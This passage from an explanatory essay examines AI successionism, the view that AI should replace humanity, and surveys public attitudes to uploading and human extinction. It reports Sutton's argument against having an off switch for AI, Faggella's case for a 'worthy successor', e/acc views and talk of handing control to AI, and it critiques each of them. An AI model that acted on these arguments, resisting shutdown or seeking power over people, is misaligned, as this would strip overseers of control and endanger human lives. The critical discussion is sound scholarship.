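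Critics of partiality often appeal to an ideal observer who takes in all suffering and gives it equal weight. Williams replies that anyone who really took in every creature's suffering, even for a few seconds, would want to annihilate the planet. He concludes that we need our limited sympathy to stay sane, and that it is not a defect reason should correct. We can still extend it to animals, and he thinks Singer's side is often right about how badly we treat them.

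This defence is incomplete, because loyalty can be wrong even when nobody lies to support it. A man who hires only members of his own ethnic group, and openly says he does so because they are his people, still wrongs the other applicants. Williams acknowledges that group loyalty often comes with lies and violence. Parents may save their own child from a fire before a stranger's, but they may not rob the stranger to pay for piano lessons. Loyalty to humans might similarly justify saving humans first, but not enslaving or deleting conscious digital minds.

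The defence also relies partly on the fact that animals cannot ask us to justify ourselves, so Williams says the only question about them is how we should treat them. He adds that it would be a serious mistake to think this way about intelligent aliens, who could argue back. Digital minds could argue back too, and an upload who did so might be a former neighbour who remembered going to the same school as us. Williams's loyalty is to a biological species, but he compares it to loyalty to a cultural group, and such groups can accept new members.

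Another of Agar's answers to the charge, as Bronstein reports it, is that racism and sexism are wrong because they harm people who exist, whereas a decision not to create posthumans is "mere existential prejudice" about beings who are only possible. This answer works well as long as no digital minds exist, and it fits the person-affecting view, but it doesn't excuse treating digital minds badly once someone has created them.

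Williams ends with a story about benevolent aliens who are better than we are at running peaceful societies. They offer to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. He then supposes they conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone, a conclusion close to Shiller's thesis. People who judge everything from outside human life could not be sure that their reluctance to agree was more than prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?" The question will not persuade someone who accepts Shiller's premises, but it shows them what their standard of impartiality could require.

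### Humans and digital minds together

Most of these arguments are compatible with digital descendants, provided that humans survive alongside them.

| Argument | Digital minds replace all humans | Digital minds live alongside humans |
|---|---|---|
| Agar's species-relativism | Objects, at least if the successors are posthuman | Objects to creating posthumans, but hardly to uploads who keep human abilities and values |
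| Agar's wager | Objects only if replacement involves destructive uploading | Objects to destructive uploading by healthy people, but not to AIs built from scratch |
| Cohen | Objects unless the gain is large enough | No objection if nothing valuable is lost |
| Frick | Objects unless the successors count as humanity | No objection |
| Scheffler | Objects unless the successors continue what we care about | No objection, and perhaps some support |
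| Williams | Objects | No objection to peaceful coexistence |

Agar doubts that coexistence between uploads and unenhanced humans would last. A scan that left the original person unharmed would avoid the risk of death, but he expects uploads to become more powerful at an accelerating rate while unenhanced humans stay much the same. The sociologist James Hughes thinks a democracy could protect everyone by basing rights on personhood, regardless of ability. Agar replies that this might work while the gap in ability between citizens was moderate and steady, but not if it kept growing. He suggests that people who expected to live for thousands of years would have a motive to test their medicines on people who did not.

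Uploads might be kinder than Agar fears, because the first ones would have human parents, friends and children. But fast uploads might forget those ties within a few calendar years. There would be less reason for his fear if uploads ran at human speed and could not enhance themselves without limit, but enforcing those restrictions would require the same worldwide inspection of computers as Hanson's limit on copying.

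Bronstein adds an objection that holds however posthumans behave. The world's poorest people lack the means to avoid even malaria, so they would have no real choice between enhancing themselves and remaining human. If posthumans displaced unenhanced humans, the victims would include people who never had the chance to enhance themselves. The harm to people now alive would count in full even on a person-affecting view.

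## The movement for AI successors

Shiller and Agar wrote mainly for other philosophers. In the 2020s, some technologists have taken the argument to parties, podcasts and social media. They defend AI successionism, the view that AI should take over from humanity and that this would be good. Moravec said much the same in the 1980s, when robots could barely cross a room, but some of today's successionists work at companies that are trying to build AI that could succeed humanity.

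### The Worthy Successor meetings

In June 2025 the magazine Wired reported on a party at a $30 million mansion in San Francisco, where guests discussed how humanity might hand over power to a superhuman intelligence. The host, Daniel Faggella, runs an AI market research company. In *Perchance to Dream*, Tangermann quotes his claim that the guests included founders of AI companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion, and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any intellectual work a human can. Faggella said the big AI labs know that AGI is likely to end humanity but do not talk about it.

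That September, Faggella held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel, who attended on condition that she name only the keynote speakers, described the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence US AI policy. Faggella told the audience they could tie all their moral aspirations "eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions", and they applauded loudly.

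Over drinks afterwards, the guests expressed different hopes. A biologist hoped that people would merge with AI and then let it direct its own evolution and ours, though he expected only a select group to make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company did not mind if no humans survived. He said the human spirit would live on in AI systems because they learn from human writing.

Faggella also interviews scientists and philosophers about what should come after humanity. The title of his episode *Martin Rees* summarizes the British cosmologist's view of machine successors as "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside".

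### What would make a successor worthy

Faggella uses "worthy successor" to mean an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to replace us. In a January interview with Wright (2026), he discussed the two traits he looks for. The successor must be conscious, and it must keep developing new abilities and new kinds of experience, which Faggella calls autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making". He borrows "potentia" from the philosopher Baruch Spinoza for the range of powers that help living things persist, such as sight, flight and speech. He wants the successor to extend that range far beyond what humans can reach. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes "potentia" to mean roughly "the spark of life". Shapiro used to believe in succession and now opposes it.

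Neither trait guarantees a good life, because an AI could be conscious, endlessly inventive and in constant pain. In New York, Faggella mentioned bliss among the experiences AI might generate, so he presumably wants happy successors. If so, he would need to add well-being as a third requirement.

In his speech in New York, Faggella gave a reason for humanity to step aside. He said that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, though perhaps not the best one, and asked why we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further.

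However, the image does not support replacing humans, because a torch can light another without going out. To show that humans should disappear, Faggella would have to add, as Shiller did, that we use resources the successors need. Even then, a small human population would use almost none of those resources.

Faggella's proposal also differs from uploading. Someone who uploads hopes to wake up in the computer, or at least to leave behind a mind with their memories and attachments. A worthy successor need not preserve anyone's memories or anything else of a particular person. The AI researcher who took comfort in human writing hoped for something closer to the language model trained on a diary, but trained on everyone's writing. For the people alive at the time, this kind of succession would be no different from dying and leaving the world to strangers. If Olson is right about identity, uploading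 would be no better for them, although the strangers would at least remember their lives.

### Sutton's four steps

The most distinguished scientist to defend succession is Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta. He pioneered reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards, and in 2025 he received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In an interview that year, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he argued that succession is inevitable:

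1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.
5. So power will pass to AIs, or to humans who have augmented themselves with AI.

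Rapid progress in AI makes the second and third steps easy to believe. The first is true, but it isn't enough to support Sutton's conclusion, because countries have sometimes restrained a technology without a world government, as they did when they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI would be much harder to restrain, because it could bring far greater economic and military advantages than those chemicals did.

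The fourth step is the weakest. One objection is that the cleverest people seldom run countries, though this may only be because people differ much less from one another in intelligence than humans do from chimpanzees. A better objection is that AIs might gain resources on someone else's behalf, just as the security guard in Carlsmith's example works for a child's parents. Power would then pass to AIs only if they wanted it for themselves or people gave it to them.

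Sutton also needs to be almost certain of every step, because "inevitable" is a strong word. If each of the four premises has an independent 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is

0.9<sup>4</sup> ≈ 66 per cent

For the argument to make succession 99 per cent certain, each premise would have to be about 99.75 per cent likely.

His conclusion is also broader than successionism, since augmented humans might be the people now alive, with greater powers.

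### The comparison with children

Sutton predicts succession and also says that "we should not resist" it, as *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk* reports. He defended this attitude to David A. Price, whose Wall Street Journal essay is excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Sutton compared AIs to children and asked whether parents would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing. He thinks people simply assume that they ought to control AI.

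If AIs are conscious, Sutton is right that switching one off could be a serious wrong. But parents control small children, and the police restrain adults who become violent. Parents can manage without an off switch because no child is strong enough to kill everybody and most children grow up with ordinary human sympathies. A superintelligent AI might be strong enough to kill everybody, and it might lack those sympathies.

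Price asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. Sutton began his answer by saying "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA". This misses the usual objection to a massacre, which is that the victims lose their lives.

In a 2023 talk, Sutton asked his audience to consider whether it would be so bad if AIs killed us all. He said that we succeeded many predecessors and that it is arrogant to think our form should last forever. But someone can expect humanity to change completely and still object to being killed. *Why I am not a successionist* distinguishes two ways in which one kind of being can follow another. In the first, our apelike ancestors had descendants who gradually became human. In the second, which is imagined, chimpanzees keep llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over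 the planet. Succession by AIs built from scratch resembles the second case, where it is much harder to see why the chimpanzees should be proud of their successors.

Matthew Barnett makes a more careful argument for equal treatment in *A reflection on the posts I have written*. He thinks future AIs will probably be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake. He argues that we should not discriminate against them for being made of silicon or trained by engineers, so anyone who wants to treat them as property must give a specific ethical reason. This is a good argument for giving conscious AIs rights, but it does not support letting them replace us by force, because equal rights would give an AI no more licence to kill people than any human has.

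### Page and the effective accelerationists

At Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, Larry Page argued that humans would eventually merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would then compete for resources until the best one won. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page accused him of speciesism. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes The New York Times's account of the dispute. The conversation was private, so the account may leave out conditions that Page would have attached.

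Page's forecast begins with humans merging with AI, which would give them a share in the outcome. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Scott Alexander doubts that this merger will happen. Surgeons could already implant swords and guns in people's arms, but nobody wants them to. Merging with an AI would mean rewiring the brain so thoroughly that it might no longer be yours. The combination would also soon fall behind AI alone. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but today the grandmaster adds nothing. Alexander expects any similar period for cyborgs to be over before anyone knows how to make them. If he is right, the competition Page described would be between AIs.

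Musk may since have moved towards Page's side. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines (Torres, 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*). That is a natural reading, though Musk did not say what should happen to humans after they have done their part.

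Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, turned a similar outlook into a movement. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who calls it a "meta-religion", founded it in 2022 under the pseudonym Based Beff Jezos. He believes the universe tends to produce increasingly intelligent systems, and that people should further this tendency by developing AI as fast as possible, even at humanity's expense. According to one e/acc website, the movement has "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure".

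Some powerful technology investors have shown support for e/acc. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who heads the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. Samuel describes such people as having come to support the successionist vision, but someone can want faster technology without wanting to be replaced. Andreessen, for example, argues for speed because he expects AI to bring people a golden age of abundance.

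### From inevitable to good

Sutton argues that succession cannot be stopped, and Verdon argues that the universe is driving towards it. Both also think we should welcome it, but something can be inevitable without being good. The Sun, for example, will eventually make the Earth too hot for life, and that will be bad for the animals on it.

Page's version connects the claims through the word "best". If "best" means the intelligence that wins, then the best will win by definition, but we learn nothing about whether it is conscious, happy or kind. Bostrom argued the same about evolution in general, that winning a competition does not show worth.

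Verdon's appeal to the universe has the same gap, because a tendency in nature can be harmful, and people often resist such tendencies, as when they treat an infection. It is also odd to urge people to help bring about what will happen anyway. If succession is certain, acceleration changes only its date. An earlier date could greatly harm people now alive, since a delay of a century would let nearly all of them live out their lives.

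If AIs are bound to take over, it makes sense to prepare by working out which AIs would be good successors and trying to build those. This is the most defensible part of Faggella's programme, and even someone who regards succession as a disaster could support it. But it requires that people can influence the character of the successors even if they cannot prevent their arrival. People who can coordinate well enough to choose a worthy successor and stop everyone else from building an unworthy one first may also be able to postpone succession.

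### Carson, Samuel and the new humanism

Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, spoke against succession at the New York symposium. He said one option was for AI to be just a tool that allowed humans to flourish. Faggella called him brave for entering "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

A successionist can reply that keeping a conscious being as a tool forever would be slavery. That would be a serious objection if the tools were conscious, but people might be able to avoid making conscious ones. Carson's option, like Faggella's, therefore depends on telling whether a machine feels anything, which is still an unsolved problem. If people judged this wrongly, Carson's society might enslave its machines without knowing it, and Faggella's might give up the only conscious life on Earth.

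Samuel's own objection is that value is always value to someone, rather than coming from "some cosmic vantage point", and that humans are valuable to humans. This resembles Williams's defence of human loyalty and is a good answer to Faggella's cosmic questions. But it does not justify ignoring digital minds once they exist, because their lives could be valuable to them.

Samuel thinks the successionists are right that humanity will not stay as it is. People have always changed themselves, and the diet that came with farming even reshaped our jaws. She therefore finds the usual defence of humanity inadequate. Her example is *Magnifica Humanitas*, the May 2026 encyclical in which Pope Leo XIV wrote that "ours is the pressing duty to remain profoundly human". Samuel groups it with views that allow technology to cure disease but not to augment the species. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls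 static humanism naive. Samuel wants a new humanism for deciding which changes to embrace and which to refuse, so that people who dislike the successionists' vision of the future have an alternative to support.

Her view that humans are valuable to humans also suggests that the people who would be replaced should have a major say in the decision. A private symposium is a poor place to collect their opinions. Samuel warns that several of the movement's rich supporters want to escape democratic control by founding colonies in space or self-governing "startup cities" on Earth.

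### Torres on extinction by another name

In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that critics who focus on successionism are missing a larger danger. Torres distinguishes people who want autonomous AIs to displace us from people who want to become posthuman themselves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appears to belong to the second group. He has said that humans must merge with machines to survive, and has signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain digitised if he dies too soon. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that uploads might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits, but that they also carry risks.

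Torres thinks both groups would bring about the end of our species. Posthumans who ran the world would have no use for ordinary humans, who would go on consuming resources that the posthumans thought they could use better. Torres therefore considers long-term coexistence "totally implausible".

This is a reasonable warning about power, but people who are no longer useful are not necessarily doomed. Hanson's pensioners are safe although they no longer work, and under Shulman and Bostrom's compromise humans would live well on one part in 10,000 of all resources. It is uncertain whether such arrangements would last. Torres also grants that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out. It is misleading to call someone a pro-extinctionist because of a consequence they neither want nor expect.

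The label has become wide enough to include Eliezer Yudkowsky. Torres applies it to him because he once wondered whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around. But Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares write on the website of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that wiping out humanity would be "a grotesque tragedy in its own right". Someone can hope that people will choose to become something happier and still be horrified by the idea of killing them.

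Torres's charge of "digital eugenics", which Vilaça rejected, fits the biologist at the symposium well, since he expected only a select group to make the transition. It fits Faggella less well, because he does not propose to decide who may have children. He could add that he ranks beings by their capacity for experience rather than their ancestry, but eugenicists also claimed to select for valuable capacities and, like him, concluded that beings with less of them should make way for beings with more.

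### Which successors would be worth having

Alexander accepts that some successors might be worth having, and tries to say which. In his optimistic story, AIs resemble the friendlier robots of science fiction. They live peacefully beside humans for a while, then leave to colonise the galaxy, where they make art, argue about philosophy and remember us fondly. In his pessimistic story, an unconscious AI kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He expects the default outcome to lie somewhere between the two, and looks for the features that would make it acceptable:

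- **Consciousness.** Alexander thinks its permanent loss might be a total loss. He hopes that anything clever enough to outcompete us must be conscious, but considers it possible that only a small subset of useful information processing produces experience.
- **Individuality.** He would be more willing to accept a society of distinct individuals than a hive mind. Millions of copies of a language model already run at once, but it is unclear whether they would form anything like a nation.
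- **Art, science and curiosity.** Any AI with a goal will need some physics. Music may be an accident of how human brains developed, so an AI optimised for one purpose might have none.

Even if AIs passed all these tests, Alexander would still have a doubt. He imagines aliens, far more advanced than us and presumably conscious, sending a fleet to kill us and take the Earth. He bets that even Page would want humanity to win. Calling this speciesist would be as strange as calling Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. Alexander concludes that rights to life, liberty and property come first, and that he would be most willing to accept AIs that did not replace us by force.

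His conditions and Faggella's two traits can give different answers.

| Successor | Faggella's two traits | Alexander's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious, curious robots who settle the galaxy and leave Earth to us | Has both | Meets them |
| One conscious, endlessly inventive mind that kills us for our land | Has both | Fails on individuality and force |
| A peaceful society of conscious artists who never develop further | Lacks autopoiesis | Meets most of them |
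| An unconscious paperclip maker | Lacks consciousness | Fails |

The second row is a serious problem for Faggella unless he adds a rule about how the successor may come to power.

Yudkowsky and Soares want strange new minds to exist one day and say they care about the welfare of all minds, including those with nothing like human values. They oppose building superintelligence soon because they think it would probably destroy the variety they hope for. Most possible minds do not care whether other minds flourish, so an AI that seized power early might prevent rivals from ever existing. In a story by Soares, an engineer is reassured that an AI's values will be complex. The AI then burns every human for fuel and fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows, no two alike, with nobody to watch them. Novelty is worth little if nobody experiences it, which is a good reason for Faggella to insist on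 consciousness as well as growth.

The story assumes that an AI's values would be close to a random draw, although developers try to train AIs to care about people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody yet understands the process well enough to choose good "seeds" for the future, and they recommend backing off until someone does.

Alexander reaches a similar practical conclusion, that the AIs he would be comfortable ceding the future to will not appear by default, and that making them takes the same kind of work as making AIs we could trust. This is awkward for successionists who say it is wrong to align AI with human values, because selecting successors for being conscious, curious and peaceful already aligns them with values that some humans hold.

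### How common the view is

Samuel writes that successionism is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. Her evidence is who attended an event, but Faggella chose the guests, and some were transhumanists who did not call themselves successionists. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, reports that Price calls such people "cheerful apocalyptics". A few prominent examples cannot show how many others agree. Despite the article's title, Sutton, at least, states his opinion openly.

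Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a different impression, formed in San Francisco. Teslo overheard people say that it would be acceptable for humanity to disappear if something better replaced it, and cites an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis, who proposes that "man evolved to mine the silicon". But Teslo thinks successionism is not popular or common, and that most people in the city want humanity to survive. She had lived there for only three weeks when she wrote this.

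She found alarmingly common support for handover, in which humanity survives but lets AI direct its future. Alexander now seems to favour a version of this, provided that people first satisfy themselves that the AI is fully aligned. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, and that the share is higher inside AI companies. This is one observer's estimate, and it does not measure support for succession, because people may be willing to let an AI govern us in order to keep us alive. Support for handover and support for succession can be hard to tell apart in conversation. *Why I am not a successionist* reports the impression that a large fraction of the AI safety community would accept humanity's replacement by a good enough AI.

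Leading figures at the labs deny wanting even a handover of control to AI. Amodei rejected the idea in late 2026, although Williams thinks Amodei's earlier writing supports it. The AI researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak have also rejected it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, believes that most AI companies know how unwelcome a handover would be but have no better plan for superintelligence. He considers every alternative worse except not building superintelligence. If he is right, companies could hand over control even if few of their staff favour it.

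Successionists could also have influence out of proportion to their numbers. In an interview summarised by Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun points out that very few people have the technical skills to build the most advanced AI, so their personal beliefs may affect decisions that matter to everyone. She finds it troubling that prominent people in the field cannot agree that humans should stay in control.

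## Surveys of attitudes to uploads and digital successors

Few people campaign for AI successors, but a succession would affect everyone. Psychologists and pollsters have asked the public about uploading, sentient AI and human extinction, and specialists about what they expect of digital minds. Most Americans oppose uploading and want to ban sentient AI, and most people think human extinction would be bad. But some of these answers change a lot when researchers reword the question.

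### Approval of mind uploading

In 2018 the Finnish psychologist Michael Laakasuo and his colleagues published studies with 952 participants, who read about a scientist uploading his mind and judged whether he had acted morally. People who cared about moral purity, or who were easily disgusted by sexual matters, were more likely to condemn him. Science fiction fans and younger people approved more. Religious people approved less in the United States, but not in Finland, which is more secular. In later work, the group found more approval among utilitarians and people with a manipulative, "Machiavellian" personality.

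People who feared death also approved more, as did people who condemned suicide. The second result surprised the researchers because the scientist's body dies in the story. It suggests these participants did not think he had killed himself.

The story encourages this reading. In the version used for *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023), a later study from the same group, a scientist injects himself with tiny robots that replace his brain cells one by one and copy the brain's functions to a computer. His body then collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. This tells participants that the operation has worked, which is the point Chalmers and Olson disagree about. The researchers also chose a method that destroys the body to avoid raising the question of two copies of one mind. The results therefore measure how people judge a man who survives uploading, not whether they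 believe anyone could survive it.

The 2023 study analysed the answers of 1,007 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated nine statements, such as "The scientist acted in a morally correct way", from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

| Belief about death | Participants | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| The conscious personality ends | 298 | 4.58 |
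| Uncertain | 369 | 4.21 |
| The conscious personality survives | 340 | 3.91 |

The midpoint of the scale is 4, so even people who believed in an afterlife were close to neutral. People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things approved less, whatever they believed about death. Uploading may appeal less to people who already expect to outlive their bodies, or who feel that their lives have lasting importance. But the correlation between approval and the feeling of mattering was only −0.19, so this feeling accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in approval. These analyses were not planned in advance, so another study would need to confirm them.

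### Would people upload themselves?

People can approve of a scientist's choice to upload without wanting to upload themselves. In *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024) asked 128 people, also from Prolific, whether they would upload if their body were dying. The participants first spent about 71 minutes on a website that told the stories of two fictional uploads. One was from *Upload*, a television comedy in which the rich buy a pleasant virtual afterlife, and the other from *Soma*, a video game whose hero has his brain scanned in 2015 and wakes up as an upload in 2104, after a disaster destroyed most of the world.

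After using the website, 38 per cent of participants said they would upload. In a 2020 pilot with 82 people, just over a quarter had said so, and Thornton and colleagues conclude that uploading has become more popular. This is weak evidence of a trend, because a sample of 128 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points and the people in the pilot had not used the website. The study also had no control group that skipped the videos, so the stories' influence on the answers is unknown.

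Agar's wager against uploading is weakest in the situation the question describes, because a dying person has little to lose. Most participants still did not say yes, and many were unsure. A majority worried that the upload would not truly be them, and only 28 per cent would accept surviving as a copy.

Most participants were troubled by the idea of no longer being strictly human, but most also thought life as an upload would be worth living. They tended to see it as a new chapter rather than a direct continuation of their old life.

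Participants also ranked their top three from a list of 13 attractions of uploading and their top three from a list of 13 worries about it. A first choice earned three points, a second choice two and a third choice one.

| | Points | Rank out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| **Attractions** | | |
| Being there for loved ones after death | 165 | 1 |
| More happiness and well-being | 98 | 2 |
| Humanity may survive | 48 | 8 |
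| **Worries** | | |
| Mental abuse or torture | 95 | 1 |
| Life would lose its meaning | 71 | 2 |
| Effect on humanity as a species | 32 | 10 |

Participants' greatest fear resembles Hanson's warning about pirates who torture stolen copies. The fate of the species ranked low on both lists. Participants apparently thought of uploading as something that would happen to them and their families, so their answers are a poor guide to what they would think of uploads replacing everyone.

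### Opposition to uploads and sentient AI

Surveys of the general population find more opposition. The Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, has run its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey since 2021. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes a supplement to this survey with a sample of 1,099 American adults, chosen to match the census in age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. The institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that 59 per cent opposed uploading human minds to computers and 71 per cent supported a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans". The survey did not define that term, so respondents may have pictured anything from improved hearing aids to cyborgs.

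The difference from Laakasuo's results may come partly from who took part. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, gave the AIMS questions to a nationally representative sample and to 1,510 Americans from Prolific in late 2024. The two groups differed significantly on 82 per cent of the questions. About 36 per cent of the Prolific group had no religion, compared with 22 per cent of the representative sample. Since people who believe in an afterlife approve less of uploading, studies that recruit through Prolific probably overstate how acceptable the public finds it.

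But the share of participants who believed in an afterlife cannot be the whole explanation. Average approval in the 2023 upload study was about 4.2, and it would have fallen only to about 4.1 if 70 per cent of participants had believed in an afterlife and the rest had been evenly divided between the other two groups. The wording of the question probably matters more. Someone may think that a scientist who uploads himself has done nothing wrong and still not want the technology to exist.

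Among people who had an opinion, support for a ban on developing sentient AI has risen with each wave of AIMS, from 58 per cent in 2021 to 62 per cent in 2023 and 66 per cent in late 2024. Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026) mentions a 2025 wave but gives no results from it.

Many supporters of a ban on sentience in AI would still want people to treat sentient AI well. In the 2023 wave, 71 per cent agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect, though only 38 per cent supported legal rights for it. In that year's supplement, 70 per cent supported a global ban on sentience in AI, and 68 per cent agreed that we must not cause language models unnecessary suffering if they become able to suffer. Since these two figures total 138 per cent, at least about 38 per cent of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

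People can oppose creating digital minds and, without contradiction, want to protect any that exist, just as they can oppose breeding dogs that struggle to breathe and still be kind to the ones already born. Agar made a similar distinction when he said that refusing to create posthumans harms nobody, because they are only possible beings. However, Pauketat and colleagues found that people who saw AI as more of a threat tended to care less about its welfare. A campaign against creating digital minds might therefore make people less willing to protect any that somebody created anyway.

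Many respondents were also unsure whether sentient AI, the subject of the proposed ban, was possible. In the representative sample of late 2024, 35 per cent thought it was possible, 25 per cent thought it was impossible and 40 per cent did not know. Yet 17 per cent believed that it already existed.

### How bad people think extinction would be

Parfit predicted that most people would see human extinction as only slightly worse than a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this by describing three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked these participants whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.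 They classed anyone who chose the second and third as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Other participants read one of four variations. In the first, the victims were zebras. In the second, the catastrophe made people unable to have children but killed nobody. The third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. The fourth included a statement that if humanity survived, it would eventually enjoy a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way".

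| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The samples contained 1,251, 855 and 196 people. As Parfit predicted, most participants did not find extinction uniquely bad in the original version of the question, but most did when the question specified a happy future. Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, as were people who work on preventing it.

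The low figures in the first row do not show that most people hold what Torres calls an equivalence view, on which extinction is bad only because of the harm done to those who die. Suppose the death of each 1 per cent of humanity counts as one point, and the end of humanity counts as a further *L* points. The first difference is then 80 points and the second is 20 + *L*, so the second is greater only if

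L > 60

Someone who thought the end of humanity was as bad as killing half the world's people (*L* = 50) would still not count as finding extinction uniquely bad.

The sterilisation version is closest to Shiller's plan for a gradual decline in births, since nobody dies early. About half of the British participants thought the greater difference was between 80 per cent sterility and total sterility. In the American sample, the increase over the original version was small enough to be due to chance. Both results concern involuntary infertility, and people might judge a voluntary decline less harshly.

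Schubert and colleagues also asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. On the total view it does, other things being equal. The average answer was 4.45 on a 1-to-7 scale, barely above the midpoint. People who thought a new happy person improves the world were somewhat more likely to think extinction bad. The largest claims for digital successors depend on the assumption that new happy lives improve the world. The public therefore gives that assumption little support, though the average may hide a split between people who firmly accept it and others who firmly reject it.

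In a blog post about the experiments, also titled *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert (2019) concludes that people's views on extinction may be fairly unstable because most have hardly thought about the subject. A brief reminder about the future doubled the share of both the British and the American public who found extinction uniquely bad.

### Extinction in the United States and China

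In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people whether it would be good or bad if humans went extinct within the next 100 years.

| Sample | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 185 people | 69% | 25% | 6% |
| China, 143 people | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| United States, 251 people | 66% | 27% | 7% |

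Respondents in the two countries gave almost the same answers. Fewer than one person in ten welcomed extinction, which would mean the death of everyone alive, but about a quarter were neutral.

When participants explained why extinction would be bad, the reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. Digital successors who continued human science and art could prevent some of the loss of progress. Most participants imagined extinction as a disaster that caused great suffering and killed everybody. On average, they still considered extinction bad without the suffering, though less so. This finding counts somewhat against even a painless replacement of humanity.

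People were less consistent about how much to do to prevent extinction. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction on its own, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that preventing it should be society's very highest priority. When another American sample ranked eight goals, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent and the median Chinese participant at 15 per cent, though this difference was not statistically significant. The median American said the chance would have to be 30 per cent before prevention became the top priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40 per cent.

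The researchers tried to lower this threshold in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Some participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million people, so that the far greater scale of extinction would be obvious. Their median threshold was 9.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the others. But the two groups gave almost the same answers when they had to choose whether society should prevent extinction or solve current social problems.

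### What specialists expect

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, including AI researchers, philosophers, social scientists, professional forecasters and people who study digital minds. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, which is narrower than the definition most of the writers above use. They asked only about minds whose lives could go at least roughly as well or as badly as a typical human's.

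| Claim about digital minds | Median probability |
|---|---|
| They are possible in principle | 90% |
| Someone will create one eventually | 73% |
| One will exist by 2030 | 20% |
| One will exist by 2040 | 40% |
| One will exist by 2050 | 50% |
| One will exist by 2100 | 65% |

Respondents who thought digital minds were possible often cited the gradual neuron-replacement argument that Chalmers uses, or said that what matters about a brain is how it functions. Doubters suggested that experience may require living tissue. Many estimates for later dates allowed for a catastrophe that would stop anyone from building digital minds, so these respondents would presumably give higher figures if they assumed no such catastrophe.

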